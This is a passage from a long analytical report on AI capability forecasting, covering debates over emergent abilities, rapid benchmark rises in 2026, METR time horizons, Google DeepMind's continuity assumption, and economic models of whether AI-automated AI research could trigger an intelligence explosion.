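The model's score rises modestly, from 7 to 9.9, if each step earns marks, but the model appears to go from almost useless to reliable if only perfect answers count. Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

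The same arithmetic limits how sudden the rise can be. For the score to go from 3 to 90 percent, the error rate per step has to fall thirtyfold, from 30 percent to 1 percent. If each new model halved the error rate, this would take about five models. On a longer task, the error rate has to be lower before the score starts to rise, but the same rise still takes a roughly thirtyfold reduction, or about 33-fold for very long tasks. Under this formula, the score would climb steeply over several generations of models, and would jump all at once only if one model cut errors enormously.

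Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models of the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only perfect answers counted, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly as they got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the small models sometimes got a whole answer right. A short test easily misses this, because a model that is right once in 200 attempts has a 61 percent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions.

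They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One required the output to match the target exactly, and the other gave a mark only if the model's first choice was the correct option. Google's LaMDA models had seemed to jump on some tests under the second score, but the jumps disappeared when the researchers measured how much probability each model gave to the correct option.

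The researchers also created jumps on purpose. A family of simple networks that compressed and restored images improved smoothly when measured by average error, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the researchers counted only images restored with an error below a strict limit.

Some of the reported jumps may have been chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tests, about 40 scoring methods and 10 model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations. A few of these would probably show a jump even if nothing unusual had happened.

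### What the reply leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were illusions, and said that models might still have real ones. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

For many kinds of work, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program with one wrong instruction may not run, and a customer who needs a correct tax return gets little from one that is 90 percent correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is Google DeepMind's account of how to prevent severe harm from AGI. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues suspect that hindsight plays some part in the smoother scores, since researchers may choose them only after seeing a jump in the ordinary score. Similarly, Wei and colleagues had found six tests on which the loss improved in small models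 while the ordinary score stayed flat, but the improvement did not tell them when the score would rise.

Some sudden changes also remain when performance is scored on a continuous scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks that differed only in their random starting conditions. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that had mostly learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. The groups remained when a continuous measure of error replaced the all-or-nothing score.

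The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent at five successive sizes. A company that trains one model of each size will see the skill appear abruptly at some point, and another company may see it appear one or two sizes earlier. Each company's results really do jump, even though the underlying chance rises steadily. Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change, at a minimum size below which no network could learn the method. That minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

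They found the same two groups after resetting part of a half-billion-parameter language model in 80 different ways and retraining it on some exam questions. One group failed to produce a valid multiple-choice answer, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. A model three times as large succeeded consistently. The two groups therefore differed mostly in whether they had learned the exam's format, which is a minor skill compared with knowing the answers.

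*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible mechanism for sudden jumps. In a transformer, "attention" determines which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. The researchers followed models of 14 to 410 million parameters through training, with ten random starts for each size. In one task, a model had to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability it gave the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply when the model learned to look back to the matching place in the sequence. Larger models learned this earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten learned it.

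To check the cause, Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the change. This recovered most of the ability, so the older version had lacked little else. One small missing piece can therefore delay a skill whose other parts are ready. This resembles the missing insight on a small scale, except that the model acquired the piece through ordinary training, without human help. The skills in these experiments are tiny, and a model learns many of them at different times, which may be why the total loss still falls smoothly.

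*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another finding, that abilities often appear when the loss falls below a certain level, more or less regardless of the model's size. This would make some thresholds predictable, but someone has to discover the level first, and nobody can do that for an ability that no model has yet.

### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

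*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports that the average error over many tasks follows a predictable curve, but leaves predicting individual tasks to later work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined that study's 46 tasks. Only 18 improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 were very noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction, or improved in a sudden breakthrough.

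Most kinds of irregularity are not jumps, so these results do not mean that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly. Some of the irregularity came from how the experiments were done. On one reading comprehension test, a second set of models showed no trend because the models were too similar to one another, but a clear trend appeared over a wider range. On another test, changing the set-up turned an erratic curve into a clean one. Lourie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to check that a trend exists for their own task before extending it.

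Besides changing a model's size, companies teach it to follow instructions or reason at length once the main training is done. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training leads to large differences between models with similar compute. A scaling law for the loss does not account for its effects.

### Two tests that rose quickly

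ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 percent, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

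The same model also scored 99.9 percent that day with a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models, and the higher one from a harness with memory features that OpenAI had designed. Changing the harness therefore raised the score by 37 percentage points. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

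FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of them. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the set too easy to remain useful.

These two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems between the two tests and reduced the set to 43. It had found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. Even if 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would still have scored 58 percent, so the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

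### An index that rose at its usual rate

Epoch also combines results from many tests into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90 percent faster than before. Epoch later estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

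From GPT-5 to Astra the index rose 17 points in 13 months, or about 16 a year. AI Impacts' formula converts this into years ahead of the trend:

17 ÷ 14 − 13 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.13 years

That is about seven weeks, and less than three weeks if the trend is 15 points a year. Both are far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump. The change in 2024 was more important, but it was a change in the growth rate. If the old rate was about 8 points a year, the faster growth had put AI roughly two years ahead of the old trend by September 2026.

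The index can rise steadily while scores on single tests shoot up, because most tests distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. Below that range every model scores near zero, and above it every model scores near 100 percent. A common description of this pattern is an S-shaped curve, on which each equal gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount. The table applies such a curve to a test on which scores rose from 5 to 97.6 percent in 14 months, assuming steady progress. The scores in between are calculated, not measured.

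| Months | Points gained on an index rising 15 a year | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 18% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 48% |
| 9 | 11.3 | 79% |
| 12 | 15 | 94% |
| 14 | 17.5 | 97.6% |

In the middle of this period, the score rises about 30 points in three months, although the index rises no faster than it does at the beginning or the end.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more steeply, but the three available fit the same kind of curve. The odds of success grew about 86-fold from March to July, roughly tripling each month. They then grew almost fourfold in six weeks between July and September, which is a little under triple each month. Three points from different models are weak evidence for any curve, and the first depends on a handful of successes, but they give no reason to think that progress on this test suddenly sped up.

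The choice of tests also makes fast rises common. New tests usually consist of problems that current systems fail, so scores start near zero. Tests on which scores then rise get more attention than those on which they stay low, and companies work on improving their results on the well-known tests. In AI Impacts' historical study, jumps also depended on what was measured, and most occurred in features that were not a product's main purpose.

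A high score may also be weak evidence of general ability. Roitblat (2025) points out in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that a system can pass a test by a general method or by one that works only on that test, and the score does not show which. This is a good reason not to infer AGI from a high score on ARC-AGI-3 or FrontierMath. It is a weaker objection to an index that combines many tests, because many methods that each work on only one test would have to improve at once.

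But a steadily rising index doesn't guarantee that AGI would arrive gradually. Nobody knows which value corresponds to AGI, or whether the last few points before it would matter much more than earlier ones. If employers need a system that can finish a whole job unaided, its usefulness may rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off, even while the index climbs steadily.

### Time horizons

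METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to ordinary work, called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
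| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected its calculations in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5's horizon could therefore be as short as 256 minutes. The correction matters little for the trend, because when horizons double every four months, a 20 percent reduction equals less than six weeks of progress.

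METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can tell from this measure whether progress jumped, slowed or continued as before after the spring of 2026.

Estimates of the growth rate also vary. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates are about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, calculated 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

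Extending the trend shows how much could change without any jump. What follows is an extrapolation and not a measurement. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. The number of doublings needed to get there from 16 hours is:

log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4

At four months each, these take 13 to 14 months. Counting from the March 2026 test of Mythos Preview, models would reach a horizon of a working month around May 2027.

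| Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months |
| 4 months | 13 to 14 months |
| 7 months | 24 months |

Someone who had seen AI only as a tool for jobs that take a day or two would probably find this sudden, even though it would follow the trend in METR's measure exactly.

A model with a horizon of a month would still fail half of month-long tasks. The arithmetic of Schaeffer and colleagues gives a rough idea of how far this is from reliable work. If a model has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, halving that chance doubles its horizon, so steady exponential growth in horizons requires only a steady fall in the error rate. With a 50 percent horizon of 167 hours, such a model would complete 80 percent of tasks lasting 54 hours, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks lasting about two and a half hours. To complete 99 percent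 of month-long tasks, its horizon would have to double about six more times, which would take another two years at the same pace.

Real models may recover from mistakes, or find long tasks harder for other reasons, so this calculation could be wrong in either direction. A test also needs results that somebody can score. Roitblat argues that much of the work of solving a vague problem is turning it into one with a clear goal, and that current models depend on people to do this. A manager's month of work includes many problems nobody has defined in advance, so a horizon measured on well-defined tasks may overstate how much of it a model could do.

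### Google DeepMind's case against large jumps

Shah and colleagues base their safety plans partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability will not jump far when inputs such as compute, data and research effort grow gradually. Their plans can handle sudden gains only if these are not too large or frequent and are confined to narrow skills. They also think it plausible that someone will build AGI by 2030. They define AGI as a system at least as good as the top 1 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

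One argument for gradual progress is that large jumps are rare in the history of technology. When thousands of researchers work on something, they divide it into many smaller problems. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts can replace one another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and their random variations partly cancel out. With a hundred independent and equal contributions, the variation relative to the total is a tenth of what it would be with one.

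Their evidence from AI itself starts with two studies of broad tests. One predicted average scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for models with ten times more compute, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. The other predicted the average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the compute. The second result is impressive, but an error of 20 points in the first could hide a considerable jump.

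They then searched for single tasks on which a model had gone from guessing to more than 90 percent in one step, and found only a few. They describe two: GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems, and GPT-4 on a test that researchers had chosen because it misled earlier models. In both cases compute had increased about tenfold or more. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fourfold a year, and a tenfold increase takes roughly 20 months at that rate. Most of the other reported jumps were smaller than 50 points.

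The 2026 results mostly fit this. On the standard harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose about 30 points from March to July and another 33 by September. Both gains were large, but neither took a system from failure to near perfection.

The different harnesses, however, illustrate a danger that Shah and colleagues describe. Most academic studies change only the model's size. But if somebody discovers a better way to use a model that is already public, millions of people would gain new abilities overnight without any further training of the model. Astra's 37 extra points show how large such a gain can be on one test, though nobody has shown a comparable gain across all kinds of work.

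Shah and colleagues think the most convincing argument for a future jump is that reasoning might cross a threshold, becoming coherent enough to make many abilities possible at once. They reply that although models benefit from writing out their reasoning only above a certain size, average scores with this method still improve smoothly as models grow. They also point out that other technologies have thresholds and rarely jump. These points make a jump unlikely but do not rule one out for a kind of ability that no model has yet had.

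They also make an exception for a new paradigm. If researchers abandoned the current approach, the old trends might no longer apply, and Google DeepMind would have to reconsider its plans. Their evidence therefore does little to rebut Byrnes's argument, because he expects a jump on the grounds that he thinks AGI needs a different learning algorithm.

The most important limit is that Shah and colleagues assume progress is smooth relative to inputs, not relative to calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, total research effort could multiply within months. Ability might then rise as much in one year as it previously did in many, and their assumption would still be correct.

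## Whether AI doing AI research could compress years into one

In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, since design is intellectual work. He thought those machines would design even better ones, and that an intelligence explosion was certain to follow.

The argument leaves out how much work each improvement takes. If a new machine is twice as good as the last but the next improvement needs four times as much work, progress slows down even when AI does all the research. Tom Davidson modeled this in a 2023 report on takeoff speeds, which included spending on hardware and the gradual automation of research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a simpler version in which the amount of hardware stays fixed and AI can improve only its own software.

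### When each doubling is faster than the last

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains that the answer depends on one number, r, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software here means everything except the hardware, including algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. It doubles when the same computers can do twice as much useful AI work.

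Suppose r is 0.5. Doubling the software then takes four times the total effort so far, and the doubling after that needs four times as much new work as the one before. The AI researchers have also become twice as productive, so the second doubling takes twice as long as the first. In general:

time for a doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If the first doubling takes six months and r stays constant, the results differ enormously:

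| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 38 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long (6, 12, 24 months and so on) | about 510 years |

With r = 2, even an unlimited number of doublings would take less than 21 months. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this hyperbolic growth in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI. They expect obstacles to turn the curve into an S shape, since no real system can grow without limit, but nobody knows how advanced AI would be when those obstacles began to matter.

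The human population is an example of growth that accelerated for a long time. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million around the year 0. Later doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they thought of better ways to farm it. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, mainly because people have had fewer children, so the acceleration ended well before any obvious physical limit.

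### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Eth and Davidson collected measurements of software improvement. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. Eth and Davidson settled on efficiency doubling roughly every six months, partly because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training.

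Effort is harder to measure, and Eth and Davidson used the number of researchers in a field as a substitute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* asks whether the result would be "foom" or "fizzle", terms it takes from Ajeya Cotra. Davidson and colleagues give Epoch's estimates for four kinds of software:

| Software | r |
|---|---|
| Training of image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
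| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best use of limited resources | 1.1 |

Three of the four are above 1, but none of them measures language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the figure for image recognition and adjusted it step by step for a future in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

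| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers cannot move on to larger computers, where easy improvements remain | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out by about 2030 | 1.2 |

Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end, each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last, and at the high end only about 60 percent as long. The median stays above 1 only because of the upward adjustments. The first, which doubles r, comes from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without it, the median would be about 0.6, and progress would slow down.

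Davidson and colleagues put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50 percent, and Davidson and Houlden put it at about 60 percent. Both figures are judgements about r, which could be well above or well below 1, so the evidence on it does not settle whether an intelligence explosion would follow full automation.

### The first year after full automation

Progress could still become several times faster without accelerating further, because automation would add much research labour at once. Davidson and Houlden imagine AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. That is 900 times as much labour, but progress would speed up much less, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and all need computers for their experiments.

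Under Davidson and Houlden's central assumptions, the extra copies would make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast, and the extra thinking speed would multiply this by 30^0.5, or 5.5, for a total speedup of about 15 times. Five AI researchers gave survey answers that implied a speedup of about 10 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems might already have found many of the easy improvements.

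They assume that software has recently accounted for half of AI progress and compute for the other half. If software progress became eight times as fast and compute stopped growing, one year would bring roughly four years' worth of progress at the recent overall rate, even if software progress sped up no further.

The same limits on parallel work weaken the feedback afterwards. Davidson and Houlden multiply the exponent in the formula by a factor p, which is 0.3 with their central assumptions:

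time for a doubling ÷ time for the one before = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, ten doublings would then take 39 months instead of 20. With r = 1.2 they would take 52 months, only eight months less than with no acceleration. The slow case also becomes much faster, taking about 15 years for r = 0.5. In this version, most of the speed comes from the first increase in research labour, and relatively little comes from the loop that people usually associate with an intelligence explosion.

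Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with different values for these quantities:

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a new paradigm. They estimate, with a fair amount of guesswork, that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before it reached its limits. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that the new systems are safe. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact figures.

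These chances apply once AI can do everything that AI researchers do. Such a system would be close to AGI under most definitions, so these are mainly estimates of the speed of takeoff. Whether feedback could make AGI arrive years earlier depends on what AI contributes to research before it can do all of that work.

### Computers for experiments

A company can cheaply copy an AI that does research, but it needs more computers to test the copies' ideas. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rest went mainly to experiments.

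How much this limit matters depends on the extent to which more thinking can replace more experiments. On Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, thinking 100 times as fast makes research 10 times as fast. But if every new idea needs a fixed amount of compute and the computers are already in constant use, the same increase in thinking speed helps very little. Two economists tried to measure this substitution from changes in the relative cost of researchers and computers, but their results were inconclusive.

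Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them. AIs doing the research could also choose experiments more carefully and make fewer errors. Some ideas, however, can only be shown to work at the scale of the largest models. Davidson and Houlden answer that companies have not been able to run more experiments of that size as their computing power grew, because the largest models grew too, yet progress has continued.

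Another argument for a large speed-up is that a laboratory with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed, would probably progress much more slowly, which suggests that labour matters. But losing most of a workforce can slow research far more than a proportional increase would speed it up, especially if computers became the main constraint after the increase.

A more serious difficulty is that new algorithms may depend on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would help only while there was enough compute to use them, and a software-only explosion would soon stop. But researchers may have looked for methods that suited larger models because they expected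 compute to keep growing. If so, they might find different ones once compute stopped growing.

Training a new model may also take months on thousands of chips, and AI researchers cannot use its abilities until it is ready. Eth and Davidson point out that a company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. An algorithm that doubles efficiency can train the same model in half the time, but that model will be less capable than one trained with the new algorithm for the full time.

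AI could also increase the supply of compute. Davidson and colleagues give about a 65 percent chance that AI-designed chips would be enough to accelerate progress on their own, 80 percent for a loop in which robots also build the chip factories, and 90 percent for all three loops together. These estimates leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Factories take a long time to build, so the loops most likely to accelerate would also be the slowest to start.

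### The slowest task

As long as people have to do part of the research, that part limits the total speed. Suppose AI does some share of the work 100 times as fast as people did, and people do the rest at their old speed:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left to people + share done by AI ÷ 100)

| Share done by AI | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
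| 100% | 100 times |

This formula is a reason to expect little acceleration from partial automation, but it also implies that the pace could rise sharply when automation is nearly complete. Raising the automated share of the work from 0 to 50 percent only doubles the pace, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the pace by more than five. People who saw modest results after AI took over half of the work could therefore badly underestimate the effect of automating the last tenth.

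AI might not speed up some tasks, such as waiting for experiments, which would keep the total well below the bottom rows of the table. AI may also improve some parts of a model much more than others. For example, if software already uses 50 percent of its chips' capacity, perfect optimisation can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process and progress then slows until AI can help with the next.

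### Ideas that become harder to find

From farming to chip making, industries have needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. The estimates of r already include this effect as seen in software so far. They are too high if the easiest discoveries are now running out faster than before.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers and mathematicians have observed that such agents make real contributions, but only on the easiest problems, the low-hanging fruit. A burst of improvements after a new agent arrives may therefore be a poor guide to how much it will contribute a year later.

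METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants' 82 improvements had together made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that people needed roughly 16 hours of work for each one percent gain, much of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, then tried to improve an already very fast version but made only small contributions. The test is useful because an outside organisation ran it, but it covers one narrow task, and its starting point had few easy gains left.

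### What the laboratories measured in 2026

Most measurements of AI's part in AI research come from the companies that sell the AI. Only the last row below comes from outside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it too relies on workers' own estimates:

| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic |
| Lines of code added per engineer per day | about 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
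| How often Claude made a better research decision than people | 50% for models of 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Staff estimates of their productivity with Claude | about 4 times as high | Anthropic |
| Share of research compute for AI that writes code | up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Technical workers' estimates of their productivity with AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | METR |

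The figures for code and research decisions, which come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, leave little doubt that AI has become much more useful in this work. But lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a program can get longer without getting better. People may also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. An influential METR study in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

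Anthropic published the 26 percent figure in September 2026. Claude did the work under human supervision, and Anthropic noted that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The company also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are consistent, because by the formula above, even completing 26 percent of the work instantly would make the work as a whole only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with tasks it does not lead, so the true effect could be larger.

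In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call how much AI speeds up AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. They suggest that governments should reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off if AI substantially automates more than half of this research. At 26 percent, Anthropic would be about halfway to that threshold, though "leading" work under supervision may be less than substantially automating it. The share rose from under 1 to 26 percent in six months and could pass 50 percent soon, but two figures are too few to establish a trend.

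OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. The claim again rests on the company's own measurement, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. The intern therefore much more clearly speeds up doing research than deciding what to study.

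OpenAI also published a chart of how much its typical researcher spends on coding agents, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The amount was close to zero in February, about $150 a day in June, and roughly $600 a day by late August. Willison guessed that the last rise came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. At 250 working days a year, $600 a day is $150,000 per researcher. This spending suggests that OpenAI considers the agents useful, but the chart doesn't measure their effect on research output.

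The writer Ramez Naam made a related criticism the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. In his view, OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks were flat, even though its models were improving on other measures. If he is right, AI's gains on general tests have not yet come with much improvement at the work the feedback loop needs. But results on one company's tasks can stay flat for a while and then rise steeply, as they have on other tests, so his reading is better evidence about 2026 than about later years.

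More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, gave the feedback more weight in a paper also from September. They wrote that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. That would remove much of the human work that now limits the pace, but the projects would still need compute for experiments.

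### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists and AI researchers, tried to calculate how strong the feedback already is. They ask whether better AI would keep speeding up its own improvement if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It requires:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms > 1

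The points are those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The return to research is the same quantity as r, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return at 1. They also estimated that the index rises by 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency multiplies by about 2.7, which is a rise of 1 in its natural logarithm.

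These two figures are at least consistent with the recent growth of the index. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year and training compute grows fourfold, the index should rise by:

6.5 × (ln 3 + ln 4) ≈ 16 points

It has in fact been rising by 14 to 16 points a year.

The remaining quantity is how much more research gets done when AI improves by one point. The increase must be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent, for the loop to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

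There is almost no direct evidence for how much productivity rises with each point. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they think is very likely too high. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

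One can also express the result as the number of further points that each point of progress eventually brings:

further points = 6.5 × ln(productivity gain) ÷ 16

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Further points from each point |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 1.01 |

This is close to being AI's equivalent of the neutron multiplication factor in the Chicago pile, a quantity nobody could measure for AI in 2006. At 0.56, each point of progress from other causes would eventually grow to about 2.3 points, and then the process would stop. For the loop to sustain itself, the same 16 points would have had to make researchers about twelve times as productive.

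Cunningham and colleagues also think that the return has been rising over the period the average covers, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but appeared to be getting stronger.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the first half of this conclusion. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that estimate, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the required gain would fall from 15 to about 7 percent per point, less than the 9 percent from Anthropic's staff. However, if training compute was still growing fourfold, the index should then have risen by about 24 points a year, and it rose much more slowly.

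The loop could also be weaker than it seems. If new AI agents have recently made research effort grow much faster than threefold, and algorithms have not improved any faster, the return to research is below 1 and the required gain is higher than 15 percent. Laboratories have not published how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, so outsiders cannot tell how fast research effort has grown.

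Two members of the group wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and meant as a first draft. They saw reasons an acceleration might stall but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 survey, conducted before most of the new measurements, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong record gave 8 percent.

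### Acceleration in some skills only

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead quickly to AGI. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, which is a narrower skill than the full range of intellectual work. AI can try many changes to a program and keep the best because a computer can check within minutes or hours whether each one makes the program faster, but much other work has no such quick test.

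Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then make years of progress in software, mathematics and games within months, while its other abilities improved at roughly their old pace. Test scores in those fields would make AGI seem closer than it was.

A narrow system might still discover something with much wider effects. For instance, an AI working only to raise its test scores could find a way to learn from far fewer examples, and its successors could use this to learn skills that are hard to test. This resembles the undiscovered learning algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, except that a machine would find it. No measurement of the present loop shows how likely such a discovery is.

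## How forecasts of AGI within a few years are judged in 2026

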